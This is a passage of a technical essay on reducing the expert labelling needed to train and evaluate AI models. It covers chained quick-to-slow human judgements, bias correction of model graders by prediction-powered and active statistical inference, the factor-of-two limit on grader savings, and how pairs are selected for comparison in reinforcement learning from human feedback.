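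Suppose that when people say yes after an hour, they still say yes after a day 90% of the time, and when they say no after an hour, they switch to yes 20% of the time. The one-hour predictor can learn these two rates from 100 questions. Suppose also that on tax questions, a yes after one minute is still a yes after an hour 70% of the time. The one-minute predictor then gives a quick yes on a tax question a 69% chance of being a yes after a day (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). The developer would need day-long answers to tax questions that started with a quick yes to estimate this figure directly, and the 100 questions may include only two or three of those.

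The chain makes systematic errors if people change their minds about tax more often than about other subjects during the long day, and the one-hour predictor was trained on too few tax questions to learn this. Christiano's post includes a term to correct such errors.

### When an intermediate answer helps

Christiano compared the method to temporal difference learning, a standard technique for predicting distant outcomes. A system using this technique adjusts each prediction to match a later one, so it doesn't have to wait for the final result. Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out when this is more accurate than learning from final results alone in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*.

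Their example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page to see which one sells most. Suppose it shows each version to 10,000 people, 5% of them click through to the checkout, and 2% of those buy. Each version then makes about ten sales, and chance typically moves that count by about a third. The indirect method estimates each version's click rate from its 500 or so clicks, then multiplies it by a single purchase rate estimated from all 50,000 clicks. This reduces the typical error to about 5%. Matching that by counting sales would take about 35 times as many visitors.

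The saving comes from pooling data across versions, since all visitors end up at the same checkout. This depends on visitors behaving alike once they get there, whichever version they saw. If one version attracts clicks with a misleading promise, its visitors will buy less often, and the indirect method will overrate it. Similarly, a chain of judgements works well if "probably true, after an hour" means much the same for every question. The developer can reduce the bias by describing each case in more detail, but then fewer cases share a description and can be pooled. Cheikhi and Russo note that the benefit can vanish.

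They also found that the method is especially good at estimating differences. In one simulated chain of 120 steps, it cut the squared error in estimating the value of a single starting point to about a fifth, and the error in estimating the difference between two starting points to as little as a hundredth. This is encouraging for training, because developers mostly want to know which of two outputs is better.

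In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) studied prediction when intermediate measurements exist only for the training data. They proved that such measurements make learning more efficient if each depends linearly on the one before, with Gaussian noise.

Chemists already combine approximate and accurate labels when they train models to predict the energy of a group of atoms. The accurate labels take far more computation to produce. *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) recommends that anyone with limited computing resources first train on many approximate labels, then adjust the whole model on a few accurate ones. But each chemical method gives the same result every time it is run on the same atoms, so the relation between the two methods is easier to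 learn than the relation between a person's first impression and her considered opinion.

First impressions can also differ from considered opinions in a consistent direction. People who have to wait before judging whether someone broke a rule pay more attention to the rule's wording, according to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025). Earlier research attributed this to people having time to suppress an immediate moral reaction. A learner can correct for such a shift if it is about the same size in every case. If the shift is large for some rules and absent for others, the learner needs careful judgements on both kinds of rule.

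### Two tasks with a clock

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, and the non-profit organisation Ought tested the idea on people. According to Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a single careful judgement could take five hours, so the team looked for questions on which a few minutes would make a difference. According to the team's code repository of the same name, a suitable question requires a fairly long process to settle with confidence but allows quick guesses that contain useful information.

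*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, reports a pilot with 500 questions for each of two tasks. In the Fermi estimation task, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. The mean of the quickest judgements, made within 5 seconds, was right 59% of the time, and the mean of the slowest, made within 320 seconds, was right 79% of the time. In the Politifact task, participants judged whether a politician's statement was true, and the mean judgement was right 56% of the time after 20 seconds and 65% after 540 seconds. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 51% or 52% of the time. Quick judgements were therefore somewhat informative on both tasks, but extra time improved accuracy much more on the Fermi task.

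The main experiment followed in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018). One of its Fermi questions was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has over 12 million people can say no in seconds, because the angle is obviously more than two degrees. Another was whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. The 2,400 coins weigh about 30 pounds and Canada covers about 3.9 million square miles, so the product is about 116 million and the answer is yes. Few people could work that out in 15 seconds.

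Participants could not look anything up for the Fermi questions. For the political statements they could search the web, and the correct answer was the verdict of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. In both tasks they gave a probability between 0 and 1, and could revise it twice as the clock ran:

| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick judgement | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
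| Further time for the medium judgement | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the careful judgement | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Judgements collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Different questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |

About a third of the judgements were careful ones, roughly 6,200 for Fermi and 2,700 for Politifact. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media. Evans and colleagues had used paid workers in the pilot, but found it hard to design a payment scheme that discouraged people from both lazily answering 50% and secretly looking up the Fermi answers.

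### Hiding most of the careful judgements

The algorithms had to predict a given person's careful judgement of a given question, whether or not it was correct. Evans and colleagues set aside some careful judgements for testing and trained the algorithms on the rest of the data. Every participant had given a quick, medium and careful judgement on every question, so the team hid some of these to simulate a tighter budget. Under "light" masking, the training data included all the quick judgements, about 40% of the medium ones and 10% of the careful ones. Under "heavy" masking, it included about 10% of the medium judgements and 3% of the careful ones, which left fewer than 200 careful judgements for Fermi and about 80 for Politifact.

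For cases in the test set, the team always hid the same person's medium judgement and hid their quick judgement with 80% probability. Most predictions therefore had to rely on other people's answers to the same question and that person's answers to other questions.

Predicting careful judgements resembles recommending films, so several of the algorithms came from that field. Nearest-neighbour filtering predicts a person's judgement from the answers of people who have answered similarly in the past. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, represents each person and each question as a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a judgement. Both methods were designed for people who rate each film once, so the team treated the same person after 15 seconds and after four minutes as two different people. The team also tried two neural networks of its own. The simplest method was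 a Bayesian linear regression that pooled all the judgements on a question and fitted a straight line to how they changed over time. It used neither the question's wording nor the person's identity.

The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual careful judgements, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all careful | Fermi, 10% | Fermi, 3% | Politifact, all careful | Politifact, 10% | Politifact, 3% |
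|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |

On Fermi questions, "always 50%" had an error of 0.138. The regression reduced this to 0.098 with all the careful judgements, a gain of 0.040. With 3% of them, it reduced the error to 0.114, a gain of 0.024, so it kept 60% of the full gain. SVD with 3% achieved 65% of the regression's full gain. On Politifact, the regression's gain fell from 0.014 to 0.010, so it kept about 71%. But even with all the careful judgements, it reduced the error by only 10% on Politifact, compared with 29% on Fermi.

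A Fermi question with all three judgements takes up to 255 seconds of human time. Under heavy masking, the average would have been about 26 seconds, because every question has a 15-second judgement but only 10% have the 60-second one and 3% the 180-second one. The regression therefore kept 60% of its gain with about a tenth of the human time. The ratio is almost the same for Politifact, at 50 seconds to 480.

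The experiment doesn't quite show that the quick judgements produced this result, because Evans and colleagues never trained an algorithm on the few careful judgements alone for comparison. Most of the gain probably did come from the quick and medium judgements. Fewer than 200 careful judgements can cover at most 8% of the 2,379 Fermi questions, and the regression learned about a question mainly from other judgements of the same question. However, if careful answers leaned towards yes or no overall, some of the gain may have come from learning that average, which could be enough to beat "always 50%". The table has no baseline that predicts only the average.

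### Why the dataset was unsuitable

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations and would probably not be a good test for future algorithms.

Their main disappointment was that quick judgements were so similar to careful ones that predicting the careful ones was easy but not very useful. Participants tended to start near 50% and grow more confident, and those who were confident at the start seldom changed. In the pilot, only about 12% moved from one side of 50% to the other when the time limit was first extended, and only 5% or 6% did at the last extension. Most also used much less time than they were allowed.

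The careful judgements weren't very good either. For comparison, the team scored an imaginary predictor that knew every correct answer and assumed that every participant would give it with full confidence. This predictor's error is the squared distance between the participants' judgements and the truth, so it also measures how well the participants did. It was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Even with up to eight minutes and a search engine, the volunteers barely beat that on political statements. The figures in the report imply that they put about 65% on the correct answer on average, so they had learned something. But they were often confident and wrong, which squared error penalises heavily. In the pilot, squared error on political statements tended to rise as people got more time.

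Differences between participants were also hard to distinguish from noise. Evans and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy on a random half of the data, then checked their accuracy on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. The median participant had answered only five questions, which is too few to show whether someone knows more about science than sport. Film recommendations work because people's tastes differ in stable ways, but this data had almost no stable differences for an algorithm to find. This is probably why a regression that did not use participants' identities did at least as well as methods that did.

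Finally, there were too few questions for an algorithm to learn anything from their wording. A person can see that the clock question is easy and the Canada question is hard, but this takes a lot of knowledge about the world. The team tried several language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions, the models mostly memorised the training data. Without using the wording, an algorithm can't predict the judgements on a question that nobody has answered yet, which the last predictor in Christiano's chain has to do.

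As remedies, the team mostly suggested choosing a different task, one in which each extra bit of effort improves the answer a little. It also recommended collecting more judgements from each person, adding practice questions, and asking for richer answers than a single probability. It had started on a task of this kind, which asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteered.

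### What language models have changed

Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with wording. A model trained on a large part of the web can recognise a dubious claim without needing millions of labelled questions. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how misleading 2,159 claims were, from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with PolitiFact's verdicts. The average score was 0.37 for true claims, 0.55 for mostly true ones, 0.77 for mostly false ones and 0.90 for false ones. These averages are in the right order, but they are weak evidence of how reliable a single score is, and some of the fact-checks may have been in the model's training data.

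Predicting the exact verdict is harder. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 could assign PolitiFact's six labels to more than 6,000 claims. Standard models without web search had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and summaries of PolitiFact's own articles brought it to 0.90.

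Those last two gains are less relevant to predicting expert judgements than they look, because the models were often finding a judgement that an expert had already made. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46% of its answers, and every summary ended with the verdict. Finding an existing verdict helps a reader check a rumour, but a new case doesn't have one yet.

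Even a model with access to every PolitiFact verdict would have helped only moderately in 2018. Evans and colleagues tested another imaginary predictor, which was given the correct answer and predicted the average careful judgement for true statements or for false ones, accordingly. Its error on Politifact was 0.112, clearly better than the regression's 0.123. On Fermi its error was 0.111, which was worse than the regression with all the careful judgements. Most of the remaining error came from variation between people and questions that the truth doesn't explain.

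Researchers can avoid part of that variation by predicting the experts' average judgement instead of one person's. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), people and a language model graded answers to questions on German tax law. The human graders disagreed substantially about individual statements, but the model's scores followed their average closely across 59 statements (Kendall's tau of 0.718). Ignoring ties, the model put about 86% of pairs in the same order as the averaged human scores. Developers often want an average, since a tax question should have the same answer whoever grades it. An average is less suitable for Evans's student who wants lectures that suit her own thesis.

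Some disagreement between experts also has a pattern. The fact-checkers in *NewsBench* (2026) agreed only moderately on whether claims from AI news reports were true, with an agreement coefficient of 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Their written reasons showed that they mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how strictly to apply the standard, for example how much evidence justifies the words "most states". The 2018 participants gave only a number, so an analyst could not have told a strict reader from a careless one. Senior fact-checkers at *NewsBench* settled the final labels. One of them also reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that the judge was right or the claim was at least debatable in 60% of them.

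None of these studies recorded a quick and a careful judgement from the same expert on the same case, so they don't answer the main question of the 2018 experiment. A better test would compare training sets that take the same amount of expert time to collect. If a quick judgement takes half a minute and a careful one takes half an hour, experts could make 200 careful judgements, 12,000 quick ones, or 100 careful and 6,000 quick ones in 100 hours. The mixture would have to beat both of the other sets, as well as 200 careful judgements combined with a language model's verdicts, which take less human time than quick judgements.

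## Estimating quality from many machine verdicts and a few human ones

A developer often wants a single number from expert judgements, such as the share of a model's answers that experts would accept. A model grader, like those for HealthBench and GDPval, can judge every answer cheaply, while experts have time for only a few hundred. The developer can combine the two sets of verdicts so that the grader's mistakes don't distort the result. How many expert hours this saves depends on how good the grader is compared with the model it grades.

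### Why more machine verdicts do not help

Suppose experts would accept 70% of a model's answers. The grader accepts 95% of the answers that experts accept and 40% of those they reject, so it accepts 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 78.5%, of all answers. With 30,000 machine verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78.0% to 79.0%. More verdicts would narrow this interval but would not correct the overestimate of 8.5 percentage points.

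In general, the error in the average is

bias = (share of bad answers × false-accept rate) − (share of good answers × false-reject rate)

Here that is 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.05, or 8.5 percentage points. The number of verdicts does not appear in the formula.

Lenient graders like this one occur in practice. *The RAT* (2026) tested model graders on systems that look up documents before answering, and found that they recognised most good answers but also passed many bad ones. The prompt alone can cause large errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of accepted and rejected examples in the grader's prompt. When most examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos and by 15.6 on another. An equal tilt towards rejections did not cause errors like these.

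Narrow intervals around a biased average can be badly misleading. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems using only a language model grader's scores. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time.

The bias usually changes with the model, so the measured scores may rank models incorrectly. If the model in the example improves from 70% to 80% and the grader's two error rates stay the same, the measured score rises only from 78.5% to 84%, and the bias shrinks from 8.5 to 4 percentage points.

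*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the ranking can even reverse when questions have two possible answers. Suppose a grader answers 80% of such questions correctly and marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong. One model answers those 80% correctly and half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. It agrees with the grader on the 80% and on the 10% that both get wrong, so its measured score is also 90%. A perfect model disagrees with the grader on every question the grader gets wrong, so its measured score is 80%. Real tests are less extreme, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the key to a multiple-choice test, the order of the ten leading models changed considerably.

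### Correcting the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a correction that works with any grader. Let f be 1 when the grader accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it, and let Y be the same for the expert. The grader judges N answers and experts judge n of them or n others from the same source. The estimate is

estimate = (average of f over N answers) + (average of Y − f over the n answers that experts judged)

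The first average is precise but biased, and the second measures the bias. In the example, the grader's average is 78.5% and the expected difference is −8.5 points, which brings the estimate back to 70%.

The correction works because, on any set of answers, the average expert verdict equals the average grader verdict plus the average difference between them. If the n answers that experts judge are a random sample, their average difference is an unbiased estimate of the average difference among all answers. This holds even if the grader is very inaccurate. It fails if experts judge only answers that are quick to read, because the grader may make different mistakes on long ones. It also fails if the developer has tuned the grader on the same n verdicts, because the grader will then look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest.

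With separate samples of N and n answers, the variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N

Using only the expert verdicts would give a variance of Var(Y) / n. When N is much larger than n, the second term is close to zero, so the correction helps if the difference between expert and grader varies less than the expert's verdicts. Survey statisticians have long used this formula and call it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

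### What 300 expert verdicts are worth

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its developer has 300 expert verdicts and 30,000 machine verdicts. If the machine grader wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, its errors cancel on average. The developer can't know this beforehand, so they still have to apply the correction.

Each expert verdict has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the average of 300 has a variance of 0.0007 and a margin of error of 5.2 points at 95% confidence. If the grader agrees with experts on 85% of answers, Y − f is 0 on those and 1 or −1 on the rest, so its variance is 0.15. The corrected estimate then has a variance of 0.15/300 + 0.21/30,000, or 0.000507. Matching that with experts alone would take 0.21/0.000507, or about 414 verdicts. If the grader agreed with experts on 95% of answers, it would take 1,209.

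| Grader's agreement with experts | Margin of error, in points | Worth of 300 expert verdicts | Worth with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 5.2 | 300 | 300 |
| 75% | 5.7 | 250 | 358 |
| 85% | 4.4 | 414 | 508 |
| 95% | 2.6 | 1,209 | 1,295 |

At 75% agreement, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the grader. The last column shows the remedy, which is to multiply f by a weight λ in both averages. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the experts, and with λ at 1 it is the simple correction. The best value is

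λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

which is about 0.64 at 85% agreement. With this weight, the grader cannot increase the variance. At $50 a judgement, the 208 judgements that the grader then saves are worth $10,400.

In practice the developer has to estimate λ, usually from the same few expert verdicts. Gao and colleagues warn that this can make the reported uncertainty too small. In their simulations with small samples and occasional extreme scores, the standard test too often indicated a difference between equally good systems. For such cases they recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the measured differences to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The permutation test needs more data to detect a real difference and assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

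### The same correction in training

Christiano's 2016 post used this correction to train the predictors in his ladder of labels. Without it, the predictors would copy any systematic error in the cheaper forecasts they learn from.

Suppose there are 10,000 questions with cheap forecasts and a random 1,000 of them also have careful labels. With squared error, the corrected training objective for a predictor g is

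loss = (average of (g − forecast)² over 10,000 questions) + (average of (g − label)² − (g − forecast)² over 1,000 questions)

On average over random choices of the 1,000 questions, the two forecast terms cancel, leaving the loss the predictor would have if all 10,000 questions had careful labels. The first term still uses all the questions, and the second moves the predictor away from the forecasts wherever the careful labels consistently differ from them.

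The correction is harder to use in training than in measurement. Suppose each careful label stands for ten questions, and one question has a forecast of 0.6 and a careful label of 1. A predictor that could fit this question separately would minimise the loss at 0.6 + 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4.6, which is not a valid probability. If nine similar questions have a forecast of 0.6 and no careful label, the best single prediction for all ten is (9 × 0.6 + 4.6)/10 = 1. The correction therefore works when the predictor has to treat similar questions alike. A large neural network that memorises its training data could learn the 4.6 instead, so the developer needs to limit how closely it fits individual questions.

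### Asking about the answers the grader may get wrong

So far, the experts have judged a random sample, so many of their verdicts go to easy answers on which they would have agreed with the grader anyway. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use active learning to ask people more often about cases where the model's prediction is likely to be wrong. They do this to make the estimate more precise, whereas active learning normally aims to improve a model.

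Each answer has its own probability π of going to an expert. The estimate is an average over all N answers of

f, if no expert judged the answer

f + (Y − f)/π, if an expert did

An answer with a 2% chance of being selected for expert judgement counts 50 times if it is selected, because it stands for 50 answers like it. On average the low chance and the high weight cancel, so the estimate is unbiased for any grader and any selection rule that gives every answer some chance of selection. If every answer has the same chance, this method reduces to the correction of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

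The variance is

variance = (1/N) × (Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))

Zrnic and Candès show that it is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this is the square root of the error rate.

Suppose the grader is unsure about a quarter of the 30,000 answers and wrong on 45% of those. It is confident about the rest and wrong on 5% of them, so its overall error rate is 15%, as before. The square root of 0.45 is three times that of 0.05, so the developer should ask experts about an unsure answer three times as often as a confident one. With 300 expert verdicts, 150 go to each group. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 557 random expert verdicts without a grader. If the developer had selected the 300 answers at random and used the simple correction, the equivalent number would be about 418.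 Choosing answers by the grader's confidence therefore gives the same precision with 225 verdicts as random selection does with 300.

Leaving out the weights would bring the bias back. Suppose the grader accepts 30 percentage points too many of the unsure answers and the right share of the confident ones. Unsure answers are a quarter of the total, so the correct adjustment is a quarter of −30, or −7.5 points. But they are half of the answers the experts judged, so the unweighted adjustment is −15 points. The estimate would be 7.5 points too low, and collecting more verdicts in the same way would not fix it. A team makes the same mistake when it reviews the most suspicious answers and reports their failure rate as the model's.

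The weights can give one verdict too much influence. If the grader is confident and the developer gives an answer only a 1 in 10,000 chance of expert review, an expert who disagrees with the grader moves the estimate by 10,000/30,000, or 33 percentage points. To prevent this, Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with uniform random selection. If each probability is the average of the rule's probability and a uniform 1%, none falls below 0.5%, and one verdict can move the estimate by at most two-thirds of a point. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) instead uses the data to choose among a range of rules that all need the same number of labels.

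If the developer uses a separate random draw to decide whether to request an expert verdict on each answer, 300 is only the expected number of verdicts, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about 17. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) develops the theory for designs that request an exact number, which suits a developer who has already booked the experts.

Zrnic and Candès tested how many labels three methods needed to produce equally narrow intervals. One task was to estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election, using survey answers and a model that predicted those answers from age, education, party and similar facts. Another was to estimate how income changes with age in Californian census data, and a third concerned protein structure.

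| Task | Labels saved compared with people alone | Labels saved compared with the correction on a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Income and age | about 80% | over 60% |
| Protein structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four rows, most of the saving came from having a good predictor and a smaller part from choosing the cases.

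When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten responses, its uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, and selecting by that uncertainty could do worse than selecting at random. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses solved the problem, and selecting by uncertainty then needed about 30% fewer labels than random selection for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. A developer with a new type of task also has few labels at first, and should probably begin with a random sample.

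### The factor-of-two limit

Many evaluations of language models cannot achieve savings of 70% or 85%. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, even unlimited machine verdicts can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed.

Their proof has two parts. The first concerns any unbiased method that combines n randomly chosen pairs of human and machine verdicts with any number of extra machine verdicts. None of these methods has a lower variance than the correction with the best λ, and that correction multiplies the worth of the human verdicts by at most

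1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts. The second part shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ the model's true score

so the multiplier is at most 2. In this condition, agreement stands for the grader's ability and the score for the model's. The comparison is fair when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The reason is easiest to see with a good model. Suppose 90% of its answers are acceptable and the grader agrees with experts on 90% of them. The grader makes as many mistakes as the model, and its usefulness depends on which mistakes it makes:

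| What the grader gets wrong | Bias, in points | 300 random expert verdicts are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | +10 | 300 |
| Accepts half of the bad answers and rejects equally many good ones | 0 | 374 |
| Rejects all the bad answers and equally many good ones | −10 | 540 |

The grader in the last row is the most useful one possible under these conditions, yet half of the answers it rejects are good. As the model improves and bad answers become rarer, the multiplier for such a grader rises from 1.8 towards 2 but never reaches it. The grader in the middle row is unbiased but less useful than the strict grader, whose bias the correction can remove.

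All three graders agree with experts equally often, so the agreement rate alone is a poor guide to how much human work a grader saves. A grader that accepted 90% of these answers at random would have no bias and would agree with experts 82% of the time, but it would save no human work.

The limit does not apply to the example of the model with 70% accuracy, because the grader's agreement of 85% or 95% was higher than the model's score. With unlimited machine verdicts, the multiplier could reach 1.7 at 85% agreement and 4.5 at 95%. If the model improves to 95% accuracy while the grader still agrees with experts 95% of the time and its errors cancel, the multiplier falls from 4.5 to 1.3. A grader therefore helps developers least when they evaluate their best models. Even on tasks where half of a model's work is acceptable, a grader with the 66% agreement measured on GDPval would make each expert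 verdict count for only about 11% more, if its errors cancelled.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the multiplier for real models from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was above 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat. When Llama 3.1 405B graded this way, the multiplier slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The limit depends only on how the grader compares with the model it grades, so it also applies to newer pairs.

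### Ways around the limit

The limit is looser when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human verdict could be as informative as up to four without the grader. Judging may be easier when the grader can check a proof against a reference solution or run a program's tests, or when it has been trained on many expert verdicts for one task. It probably isn't easier for open-ended medical or legal advice, because the grader needs much of the knowledge that the answer required.

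The proof also assumes that people judge a random sample, so active selection can exceed the proof's limit. The strict grader in the table never accepts a bad answer. It rejects 6,000 of 30,000 answers, and half of those rejections are mistakes. Suppose the developer spreads 150 expert verdicts over all the answers, adds 150 among the rejected ones, and treats each rejected answer as 50% likely to be good. The 300 verdicts are then worth about 1,580 random ones, compared with 540 in the table.

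Such a large gain requires that the grader's mistakes lie in a small group that the developer can identify. A lenient grader's mistakes are among the answers it accepts, which are usually the large majority, so the developer again has to find rare failures, as in Dasgupta's circle example. Dorner and colleagues also tried dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately. When the model was about as good as the grader, adding machine verdicts rarely improved the estimate more than doubling the number of human verdicts would have, using the same groups and no grader.

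Later work also found that the gain depends heavily on the grader and the task. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that corrected machine verdicts had the largest advantage over human verdicts alone when about half of the answers were correct. This is consistent with the table, where nearly all the answers are good and the grader adds little. *The RAT* found that machine verdicts added to 200 human ones could not replace even a modest number of further human verdicts, because the graders passed so many bad answers.

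### Comparing two models

Developers usually want to know which of two models is better. To compare them, Gao and colleagues apply the correction to the difference between the two models' scores on the same input. The share of human labels saved is then roughly ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in machine scores. A ρ² of 0.4 saves about 40% of the labels, and halving them takes a ρ² of about 0.5. Since ρ is squared, even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels.

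They tested this on six sets of professionally rated translations. Each trial drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with only a machine score. The corrected intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. MetricX, a trained metric, narrowed them much more than BLEU did, an older measure of word overlap. Having people score different inputs for each system, instead of the same inputs for both, raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

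A developer may be tempted to save further by measuring the grader's error rates on one model and using them to correct the scores of the next. The usual formula for this is

corrected score = (share accepted − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate)

For the first example in this section, it gives (0.785 − 0.40)/0.55, or 70%, which is right. Suppose the next model has a true score of 80% but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the grader accepts 60% of them. The grader then accepts 88% of all answers, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 87%. The developer would report a 17-point gain when the real gain is 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons are fragile because a correction that is valid for one model may not be valid for another.

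Buying new expert verdicts for each model is safest, but it is expensive for a developer who tests a new version every week. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between types of output. This accounts for some of the variation, but the developer still has to know how much the error rates could have changed.

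When the grader compares two answers directly, it may also favor answers for their length or elaborate style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine how much of a preference for long answers is bias and how much reflects their quality. A developer can check this with a few trusted human labels for each grader and task. A developer who controls how answers appear can also show the grader the same content in different forms, so that any preference must come from the presentation.

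## Choosing which pairs of answers people should compare

When people judge answers by comparing two at a time, someone has to choose which pairs to show them, and thirty answers to one question make 435 possible pairs. An active learning algorithm would normally choose the pair about which the reward model is most uncertain. Researchers have tested this rule against random choice since 2017, and it has outperformed random choice less often than the theory suggests.

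### Learning from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games without giving them access to the score. Instead, a person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The person could also call a tie or skip the pair. Three processes ran at the same time:

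- The policy acted in its environment and trained to raise the scores that the reward model predicted.
- The software cut clips from this behaviour and sent pairs of them to a person.
- The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an allowance for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

To choose the pairs, the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the same comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each model predict which answer a person would choose, and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

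Each of eight robotics tasks used 700 comparisons, and each of seven Atari games used 5,500. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The Atari results were more mixed, and on Qbert the system never got past the first level with human feedback. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

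Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs. In this test, a program used the real score to label 700 pairs for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each game. They report that choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing randomly in some tasks, and they call their rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to rank pairs by how valuable they expected the information from each answer to be, but left this to later work.

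Collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, instead of throughout training, had a clearer effect. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Developers can avoid this problem by asking about random pairs from the current policy, but not by carefully selecting among old pairs.

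Christiano and colleagues also doubted that reducing the number of comparisons further was worth much. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, the same five hours would cost $555, or about 22 times as much as the computing. Selecting pairs is therefore worth more effort when experts make the comparisons, provided that it works.

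### Looking for the cause in small worlds

A follow-up project in 2018 dropped the disagreement rule and chose pairs at random. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, investigated why the rule had mixed results. Clarke tested seven possible explanations on very simple tasks, with a program in place of the human annotator.

One of the rules in the thesis, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement or BALD, separates *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise that more data would not remove. It estimates the epistemic part from an ensemble:

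disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If three models give one clip a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of winning, the difference is 0.69 − 0.36, or 0.33. If all three give it 50%, the difference is zero.

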